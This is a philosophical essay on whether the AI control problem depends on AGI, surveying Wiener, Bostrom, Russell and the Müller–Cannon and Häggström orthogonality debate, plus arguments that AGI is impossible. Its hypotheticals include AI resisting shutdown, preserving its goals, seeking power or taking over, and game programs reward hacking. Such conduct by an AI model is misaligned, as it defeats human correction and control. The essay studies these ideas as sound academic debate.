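# Whether the AI control problem presupposes artificial general intelligence, and what follows if AGI is never achieved

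## What the control problem is, and what it could mean for it to presuppose AGI

The control problem is how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing what people want, and how to correct or stop them when they do not. Its strong form concerns systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Writers often discuss the control problem together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A common objection is that the control problem assumes AGI is possible, so the problem goes away if AGI is impossible, incoherent as an idea, or never built. Whether this objection works depends on which version of the control problem is meant and on what "assumes" means.

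### Four kinds of system

Narrow AI is competent at one task or one family of tasks. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a standard example. Narrow systems can still be complex or dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, counts self-driving cars as narrow and excludes them from its scope for that reason.

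General-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can be used for many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote or advised on, defines it in contrast to systems "specialised for one specific function or domain". This definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill. The report also describes the abilities of such systems as "jagged", because leading models could answer expert science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture. A system can therefore be general-purpose without being AGI.

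*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) defines AGI as "the capacity to perform any intellectual task performed by a human" and gives the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example. Researchers disagree about how to make this definition more precise, about whether the strongest models of 2026 already meet it, and in some cases about whether the concept has any clear content. A superintelligence would greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Agar's example is Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

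The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "general-purpose AI" to mean something much stronger than a chatbot. In Russell (2022), *If We Succeed*, the phrase means systems that can quickly learn to perform well at any task people perform well, and in a written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Russell (2023) gave AGI as another name for it. Russell's warnings about general-purpose AI may therefore be about quite different machines from those in the international report's warnings.

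### From Wiener to Russell

The worry is older than the term AGI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used a checkers program as his main example. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces could move, and chose the play with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and reviewed the record of past games to find the weights that best matched wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

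Wiener's argument rested on speed and missing information. It cannot have depended on general intelligence, because a checkers program is about as narrow as a system can be. To stop a machine in time, an operator has to know that it is going wrong, and a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about his body's position. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that trains on war games and then wins a real war on points, at the cost of national survival. He advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people desire,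 "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener thought the danger would grow with machines' ability. He compared intelligent machines to clever slaves, and held that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But he wrote that machines can be dangerous without surpassing human intelligence, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead of them at some level for a long time.

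Five years later, the statistician I. J. Good turned the discussion to an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and those better ones still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wanted the machine built, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the passage where Good adds control as a proviso. The machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

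Good also predicted that somebody would, more probably than not, build the machine within the twentieth century, as Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* records. Nobody did, which counts against Good as a forecaster but doesn't affect his reasoning about what would follow if such a machine existed.

The best-known formulation of the problem comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". Bostrom adds that, unlike the owner of Wiener's factory, who could reprogram it after surviving a bad year, people would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

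Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) frames the control problem as the "gorilla problem", named after a species whose future now depends on what humans allow. It asks whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence, as quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. This framing is close to Bostrom's, but Russell's diagnosis is close to Wiener's. Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Outside artificial settings such as a simulated chessboard, people can hardly ever state their objectives completely and correctly, so the machine pursues a misspecified one. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has some reason to let people switch it off, because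 their attempt to do so is evidence about what they prefer. Russell's summary of the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, illustrates the fault with the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which are far from AGI. Russell therefore states the problem for machines more intelligent than humans, but explains it by a defect that limited machines share.

### One name, several problems

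In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) lists more than thirty definitions of the control problem and of neighbouring terms such as "AI alignment". They vary widely in scope. One concerns how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, which applies even to a spreadsheet assistant. Another concerns how systems with "an arbitrarily high degree of intelligence" can remain strictly under human control, which applies to no existing system.

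Yampolskiy also divides the control problem by type of system, into problems for narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence, and AI that recursively improves itself. The problem for narrow AI includes present-day concerns such as fairness, accountability and transparency, and covers both static systems and systems that learn. Yampolskiy considers it solved for a static program that plays tic-tac-toe, because engineers can verify the source code and the program is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". Wiener had also used tic-tac-toe as an example of a game simple enough to have a complete theory, which checkers lacked in 1960. The tic-tac-toe and checkers programs are equally narrow, but the checkers program learns, and its maker cannot fully work out the game in advance, so narrowness alone does not determine whether a system is easy to control.

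Yampolskiy analyses only the hardest entry in this classification, superintelligence that recursively improves itself. The justification comes from computer science, where the worst case shows what resources a full solution would need. Anyone who could control the hardest kind of system could presumably control the easier kinds too. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't work in reverse. Yampolskiy concludes that full control of the hardest kind is impossible, which implies nothing about a learning program in a bank or a power grid, and leaves those easier cases to future work. The paper's final definition is also narrow, because it covers only how people can stay safely in charge while they enjoy the benefits of "a superior form of intelligence". A tic-tac-toe program is not a superior form of intelligence, so under that definition it has no control problem, although the same paper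 had just described its control problem as solved.

Official definitions of "loss of control" have since moved the other way, towards systems that already exist. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, found that some researchers use the term to mean an AGI or superintelligence suddenly escaping from a developer's laboratory, others to mean humanity slowly losing power as it grows more dependent on AI, and others to mean failures in present-day systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in the paper, refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require the model to be as intelligent as a person.

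### Three readings of "presupposes AGI"

To presuppose something is to take it for granted instead of claiming it. "Has Maria stopped smoking?" takes for granted that Maria used to smoke. If she never did, neither yes nor no is a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) explains that the hallmark of a presupposition is that it usually remains when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. "Maria has not stopped smoking" also takes for granted that she used to smoke.

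The most literal reading of the objection is that the control problem presupposes AGI *by definition*. Without AGI, "How can people control it?" fails in the same way as the question about Maria, because "it" refers to nothing. This is roughly right about Good and Bostrom, whose definitions name a machine far beyond human level, but wrong about Wiener and the European code. Even Bostrom's definition fits this reading only loosely. Russell points out that abilities vary too much between branches of cognition for AI to "exceed human intelligence" at a single moment. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. If so, a system might outstrip people in enough areas to be very hard to control, yet lack some ordinary human skill and so not count as AGI.

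A further difficulty for the literal reading is that Bostrom's claim is conditional. The encyclopedia's example is "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts." On its own, "the knave stole the tarts" takes a knave for granted, but the whole sentence does not commit the speaker to there being one, because the "if" clause supposes a knave only for the sake of argument. In his preface, Bostrom likewise introduces superintelligence with "If some day we build machine brains", and he says that the book's argument does not require a breakthrough to be near. A proof that AGI is impossible would therefore not show that Bostrom had assumed something false.

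Such a proof would still make the conditional useless as a guide to action. In the system of logic the encyclopedia uses to analyse that sentence, a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. If nobody can build AGI, then "if somebody builds AGI, it will be hard to control" and "if somebody builds AGI, it will be easy to control" are both true. Many philosophers doubt that everyday conditionals work this way, but even if they are right, a conditional whose "if" clause can never come true doesn't guide anyone's actions. The objection that the conditional is useless is therefore better than the objection that it assumes something false.

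Agar, who expects AGI to arrive eventually, draws a related distinction between two claims. The first is that progress in AI is likely to yield a superintelligence that forms the goal of wiping out humanity, with little anyone could then do. The second is that there would be little anyone could do *if* a superintelligence formed that goal. Agar argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only the second claim, while the call to delay AI needs the first.

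The objection can also mean that the evidence for the control problem presupposes AGI. On this reading, the question makes sense for any system, but every good argument for expecting disaster has general intelligence among its premises. These arguments include the orthogonality thesis (more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal) and instrumental convergence (agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources). Wiener's argument doesn't have this premise, since it requires only a fast machine, a poorly informed operator and a badly stated purpose. But it mostly gives reason to expect smaller disasters. The bottle factory ruins one owner, and the war machine destroys a country only because somebody has already connected it to the weapons. The evidential reading is therefore more plausible for permanent, worldwide loss of control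 than for loss of control in general.

Or the objection may be that the problem presupposes AGI *in practice*, so that work on it is worth doing only if AGI is likely. This is a claim about how to spend effort, and "likely" is an oddly high bar, since people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows that goes looking for an owl egg, hoping to raise a helpful owl. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, though they have none to practise on. If the flock finds no egg, their work is wasted, but they have to decide whether to do it before they know. A high probability of AGI would not settle the matter either. Agar thinks the solution to the control problem will come out of progress in AI itself, so delaying AI would delay the solution.

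### Where the disagreements fall

A standard identity of probability theory helps to place these disputes. Let G be the event that somebody builds AGI, and let "loss" be the event that people lose control of AI systems, both within some fixed period. Then

P(loss) = P(G) · P(loss | G) + P(not G) · P(loss | not G)

The bar means "given that". The first product is the chance that AGI arrives and people lose control. The second is the chance that AGI never arrives and people lose control. Since AGI either arrives in the period or does not, the two cover every case.

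People who hold that AGI is impossible set P(G) at zero. Bostrom's central argument is about P(loss | G). He argues that control would be hard given superintelligence, which he expects to follow AGI. Agar replies that P(loss | G) is low. Wiener's factory and Russell's social media example concern P(loss | not G). Anyone who says that the danger requires general intelligence is in effect saying that P(loss | not G) is close to zero.

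Suppose, for illustration, that P(G) is 0.5, P(loss | G) is 0.2 and P(loss | not G) is 0.02. The total probability of loss is then 0.10 + 0.01, or 11%. If AGI were proved impossible, P(G) would fall to zero and the total would drop to 2%. The proof would remove most of what worries Bostrom, but the control problem would disappear entirely only if P(loss | not G) were also negligible, and no argument about the impossibility of AGI can show that by itself. Someone who thinks AGI is an incoherent idea has a different complaint, that G names no definite event and so nobody can fill in the equation.

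The figure for P(loss | not G) also depends heavily on what counts as loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Barrett and colleagues take their framework from safety engineering, where control is lost whenever a controlled system goes outside its safety limits. By that definition, loss of control without AGI is close to certain over any long period, because ordinary industrial accidents count.

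## The view that the argument for danger needs general intelligence

Philosophers rarely defend the evidential reading at length. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) as an exception to the general lack of scholarly criticism. Müller and Cannon try to find a version of the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction that works. They fail, and they think the argument itself is at fault, because a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but a machine with general intelligence could also reconsider a destructive goal.

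### One word, two kinds of intelligence

In their reconstruction, the argument has two premises. The first, the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, a risk of human extinction.

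"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with two orthogonal axes, a point can have any value on one axis whatever its value on the other. If intelligence and goals are independent in the same way, a brilliant machine could have the goal of counting grains of sand or making paperclips, to use Bostrom's examples. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, which Müller and Cannon take to be paradoxical goals such as becoming less intelligent. The argument depends on the thesis because a superintelligence that was bound to behave ethically would presumably not wipe anyone out.

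Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the singularity claim it means general intelligence. Superintelligence is measured against human performance, so the reader imagines something like a more capable person. In the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal without reflecting on whether the goal is worth having. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

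They summarise the tension in a small table that checks two kinds of intelligence against orthogonality and existential risk. Instrumental intelligence is consistent with orthogonality but apparently not with existential risk, and for general intelligence it is the other way round. Both "inconsistent" entries carry a question mark, and they spend most of the paper trying to justify those two entries.

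An obvious response is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon find that plausible but don't think it helps, because the thesis would then hold for only part of what a general intelligence can do, and its other abilities might still lead it to change its goals.

### Could a general intelligence keep any goal?

One way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that people can reflect on their goals, especially when two conflict, and sometimes revise them. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to see that as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same.

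To block this, a defender of orthogonality would have to say that the machine could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them after reflecting, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon want a substantial argument for any of these claims, because humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might explain why reflection would not change a machine's goal. The first is relativism, on which every goal is as good as every other, so reflection cannot reveal a better one. They object that people who warn about extinction neither state nor defend this assumption, and that it would weaken the warning, since extinction would be bad only by the speaker's standards. The second is that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and not be moved. They allow that this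 is possible, but they doubt that moral insight can exist without motivation, and they say that an argument that relied on this assumption would no longer need orthogonality. This last point is weak, because many defenders would say that a machine that knows better and doesn't care is exactly what they meant by orthogonality.

### Can a game-playing program leave its board?

The other way to repair the argument is to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout. Müller and Cannon point out that superhuman instrumental systems already exist. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, play far better than any person, and neither threatens humanity. A chess program has no information about the world outside the game, or even about what the pieces look like. Its "frame", the range of things it can treat as relevant, is a board of 64 squares.

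Steve Omohundro, one of the first to write about the drives that advanced AI might have, imagined a chess computer whose only goal is to play as well as possible. After much self-improvement, it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help, and it might even conclude that killing everyone is the safest course. Müller and Cannon accept that such a machine would be dangerous, but they say it became dangerous by stepping outside chess, and they regard moving between narrower and wider frames as a mark of general intelligence. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

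Müller and Cannon then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go program. Believers in the standard argument expect it to work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. This limit looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon, who ask why a machine that can realise what is relevant should stop before realising that its goals need examining.

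Real Go programs do consider only the board, because their designers gave them a representation of nothing else. But widening a program's frame can mean either representing more of the world, such as power stations and opponents who take bribes, or judging its final goal by some further standard. A richer representation would let the program discover the off switch, but it isn't obvious why that should give it any reason to value something other than winning.

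Müller and Cannon concede at the end of the paper that highly capable instrumental AI could still do very significant damage through bad design or bad use, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. They deny only that a general superintelligence would cause it, and write that the control problem would then take "a very different shape". Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates a narrow control problem, about staying in control of a superintelligence, from a wide one, about making sure that an AI system turns out well for people. Given the concession, the wide problem remains even without a superintelligence.

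### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since by definition it can do what people can. He also rules out a machine that revises its goal and then ignores the new one, because in AI theory a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect. The remaining question is whether reflection would change anything.

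Suppose that something prompts a paperclip-making superintelligence to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two it needs a standard, and the only one it has at that moment is the number of paperclips. So it estimates how many paperclips there would be if it kept its goal, and how many if it switched. It switches only if

E(paperclips | switch) > E(paperclips | keep)

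where E stands for the expected number. A machine devoted to ecosystems would make few paperclips, so the condition normally fails and the machine keeps its goal. Writers on AI call this tendency goal integrity or goal preservation. They count it as a case of instrumental convergence, along with survival, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources.

Häggström then describes a case where the condition holds. A far more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and tells it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser does the same calculation as before, gets the opposite answer and rewrites its goal. It has reflected on a final goal and abandoned it, but only because it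 calculated that doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) treats such cases as exceptions to a strong version of the thesis, on which any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases do not contradict a weak version, on which each pairing is possible in some environment.

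Häggström deals with AlphaGo+++ in the same way, by distinguishing the ability to consider a proposition from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the proposition is false (other things being equal), and greater intelligence would make the machine less likely to accept it, just as it would make the machine less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese.

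The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its goal of making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that simple, stable final goals are possible.

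Häggström thinks a particular combination of views about ethics could make them impossible. He calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines the claims that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. If all three are correct, a superintelligence would give up making paperclips to do whatever morality requires. Even that might not save humanity, since morality might require something people would not survive. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that extinction would be the ethically best outcome.

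Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, *q*. If *r* is the probability of catastrophe given that the Tall Order is false, the overall probability of catastrophe is at least (1 − *q*) · *r*. Somebody who thinks the Tall Order is as likely as not should therefore at most halve *r*. Häggström concludes that the risk is above zero and so the argument stands. That would be a very weak standard on its own, but he says that he does not mean a tiny probability, and he estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10%.

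### What critics have added since

Müller and Cannon also asked for criticism of their paper on an internet forum. One reader objected that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* be out of control, whereas the paper's premise says that it *would* be. They agreed that this mattered and that the argument might be structured differently without the stronger premise. Another reader gave AIXI-tl as an example of extreme intelligence with a fixed goal. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined agent that needs too much computation for anyone to build. Müller and Cannon replied that it cannot reason about its goals, so it is not an example of a reasoner that examines its goals and keeps them. Several readers argued that an agent can consider a moral claim without being moved by it. In response, Müller and Cannon acknowledged that they had no theory of how goals relate to one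 another or of what a judgement about goals must be based on.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung 2024) develops the readers' point into a full reply. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Dung also thinks that Häggström concedes too much to moral realism. Philosophers who hold that moral judgement always motivates are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung does not find comforting.

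Müller and Cannon's main evidence was that human beings revise their goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning. Alternatively, people and machines may differ. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a reward, designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing programs have become superhumanly good at collecting points by going round in circles. This evidence also counts against *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which rejects the orthogonality thesis, arguing that an organism's learning depends on what it needs to survive. That may be true of organisms, but these programs learn without any history of needing to survive.

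Dung leaves open whether designers could also produce skill at a wide range of complex real-world tasks with almost any reward. This may be the most important question, and nobody knows the answer. If they could not, breadth would put some limits on goals after all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) offers some evidence that it does. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the ground that the point of a cure was to save lives and prevent suffering. Its answer shows that a model with broad training can understand what people meant by a badly stated goal. Given Dung's distinction, the answer is weaker evidence about what would move the model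 to act.

Other philosophers have attacked the mechanism behind Häggström's paperclip example. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose that Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has. A critic answered that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it.

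The dispute depends partly on how an agent values the future. Häggström's machine judges the state of the world at every future time *t*, written *s<sub>t</sub>*, by its current goal, *V*<sub>0</sub>, so it maximises the expected sum of *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*) and protects *V*<sub>0</sub>. Another agent might judge each state by the goal it will have at that time, *V<sub>t</sub>*, and so maximise the sum of *V<sub>t</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). Another critic pointed out in an exchange with Southan that such an agent would have an incentive to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. Southan replied that the paper does not predict that machines will change their goals, and agreed that there may be other reasons to expect them not to. Häggström's mechanism therefore works for machines of the first design, but whether developers will build them is an engineering question that the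 concept of rationality does not settle.

Thorstad makes a different objection, which would apply even if goals never changed. Power would help an agent achieve most goals, but this does not show that the agent would seek power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The paperclip maximiser has no such scruples only because the example gives it a single goal. Thorstad's objection is better than the charge of equivocation because it applies even if the argument uses one notion of intelligence throughout. The argument would still need a reason to expect such extreme goals.

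### How much breadth the argument needs

If Häggström is right, the argument needs a machine that can deal with much more than a board game, though not one that would revise its goals on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon's own model of instrumental intelligence is a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which refers to achieving goals "in a wide range of environments". To resist a shutdown, a machine has to represent the switch, the people who might use it and the effects of its own actions, and getting better at chess will not give it the ability to represent any of these.

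This kind of breadth falls well short of AGI. An AGI has to be good at many things that don't affect whether anyone can stop it. A machine that planned, persuaded and wrote software better than any person would be just as hard to control if it were bad at counting the objects in a picture. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity through superiority in some strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. Even Good's intelligence explosion depends only on a machine's skill at designing other machines. Swoboda and colleagues write that the scenario of AI with misaligned goals "typically assumes" AGI or superintelligence. That is a fair description of the literature, but the reasoning requires less than either.

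However, breadth without much power would not be enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that most final goals give an agent reason to seek power, but shows that this idea often fails to predict what the agent will do. It is often impossible to tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Instrumental convergence is therefore least useful for predicting what systems of modest ability will do, and expecting them to cause a worldwide disaster requires a different argument.

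Müller and Cannon suggest that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through some widening of frames, to unlimited reflection on goals. They mention a possible "middle way" for designers but do not pursue it. A machine in the middle could discover the off switch without considering whether winning at Go was worthwhile. If they are right about the far end of the continuum, full generality would bring some protection, because the machine could reconsider a terrible goal. A machine that fell short of AGI might lack that protection. So their argument, if it succeeds, gives a reason to lower P(loss | G), the chance of losing control if somebody builds AGI, but not P(loss | not G).

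## The view that AGI is impossible, so there is nothing of the kind to control

Some philosophers and scientists argue that nobody can build AGI, which would make P(G) zero. The older arguments for this differ on what machines must lack. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people can always see that this sentence is true, so no machine that works by formal proof can match a human mind. Hubert Dreyfus argued that skill comes from having a body and growing up in a culture, so a computer might know facts but would never know how to cope with everyday life. John Searle imagined someone in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

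Control concerns what machines do, so Searle's argument doesn't bear on it. The person in the room gives the same answers as a Chinese speaker, and a machine without understanding could act just like one that understands. If sound, Dreyfus's argument would limit what machines can do across a wide range of tasks, while Lucas and Penrose's would limit it only in mathematics. Lucas and Penrose's argument also requires that people can recognise the unprovable truth for every such system, which the philosopher Simon (2024) doubts in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* He adds that even if people can do this, they might deal with the rest of the world using only abilities that a computer could have.

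### From a complex brain to "AI without fear"

The most detailed recent case against AGI comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book first appeared in 2022, and the second edition keeps its core argument. Slightly compressed, it goes like this:

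1. The human brain and nervous system, which produce human intelligence, are a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can ever make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.
6. Therefore machines with more than human intelligence are impossible, and so is the "Singularity", an explosion of ever more intelligent machines.
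7. Therefore machines will never rule the world, and people can have, as the subtitle puts it, "Artificial Intelligence without Fear".

"Complex" is a technical term here, and Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, describes the seven features that define it. A complex system gains and loses parts over time. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Averages over its possible states do not predict the path it will take, and small differences at the start can lead to large ones later. The weather and the stock market are examples. The opposite is a "logic system", whose behaviour engineers can predict from physics and logic. In Landgrebe and Smith's view, every machine is a logic system, including a computer running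 any program.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to language because they think that mastering it is necessary and sufficient for AGI. What someone will say next depends on the whole situation and on what the speaker intends. After a few exchanges, a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the galaxy. They conclude that nobody could collect suitable training data. Chatbots now hold long conversations, but Landgrebe and Smith deny that these are conversations in the full sense.

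The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is that modelling a brain is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", not just very hard or expensive. The book compares this to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Some practical evidence also supports Landgrebe and Smith. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by an anonymous reader, gives the example of a millimetre-long roundworm with only 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Researchers have mapped all the connections between the worm's neurons and still cannot model its behaviour.

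### Two meanings of "cannot"

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) replies that the fourth premise is ambiguous. It could mean that no *known* method can model a complex system (the "epistemic cannot") or that no such method can exist (the "logical cannot"). He thinks that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but support only the epistemic one. Their book contains no proof like Turing's, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program could solve the halting problem. Instead, they survey the existing kinds of model and find them all inadequate. To rule out new kinds, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible. Rapaport says that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have ruled out the calculus in the same way.

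Rapaport also rejects the second premise. Suppose a function *f* describes how a person responds to situations. A machine *simulates* the person if it computes *f* by any method, and *emulates* the person if it computes *f* the way the person does, perhaps down to the same internal steps. He says most AI researchers want only simulation. There is also no single correct *f* to copy, because people differ, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

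Much of the disagreement is about how good a machine has to be. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport asks whether the cars would have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, who manage complex traffic without proof. People act on incomplete models of the world all the time, and Rapaport thinks they have to, since anyone who tried to account for everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

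Landgrebe and Smith have answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. Their definitions support this, since they count a model as adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose. They say nobody can model even a parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem without trial and error, so nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence, even roughly. But having no idea how to do something is what Rapaport means by an epistemic "cannot". They also trace the limit to human biology, which they think has given people a mathematics that can describe only regularities. That would be a fact about human beings rather than an a priori truth of mathematics, and it would leave open whether something other than a human mathematician could find the model.

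The third premise also has a problem, because engineers often produce an ability without first modelling it. Landgrebe himself has compared the design of deep neural networks to alchemy, since designers try different data and architectures until something works. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly but still don't understand feathers.

### One hurricane and hurricanes in general

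Simon finds two arguments in Landgrebe and Smith's work. The first, which comes mainly from an earlier paper of theirs, is that people cope with complex systems such as markets and the weather, but a computer could do so only by modelling them well, which is impossible. Simon questions whether people do cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. His longer paper gives the example of people who can't tell whether it will rain and so pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If getting by in this way counts as coping, a computer could do it with rough models, and rough computer models are already the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. If coping means more than this, people can't do it either. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the argument is flawed as Simon formulates it, but they deny that their book relies on it.

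Simon replies that the second argument, about emulating the brain, confuses copying a particular thing with making another thing of the same type. Forecasters can't tell exactly when and where a particular hurricane will make landfall, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the complexity of the brain might prevent anyone from building a machine that makes every choice a particular person would. That would be a problem for uploading a person's mind to a computer, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anybody. Simon compares it to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer but were perfectly good for making music.

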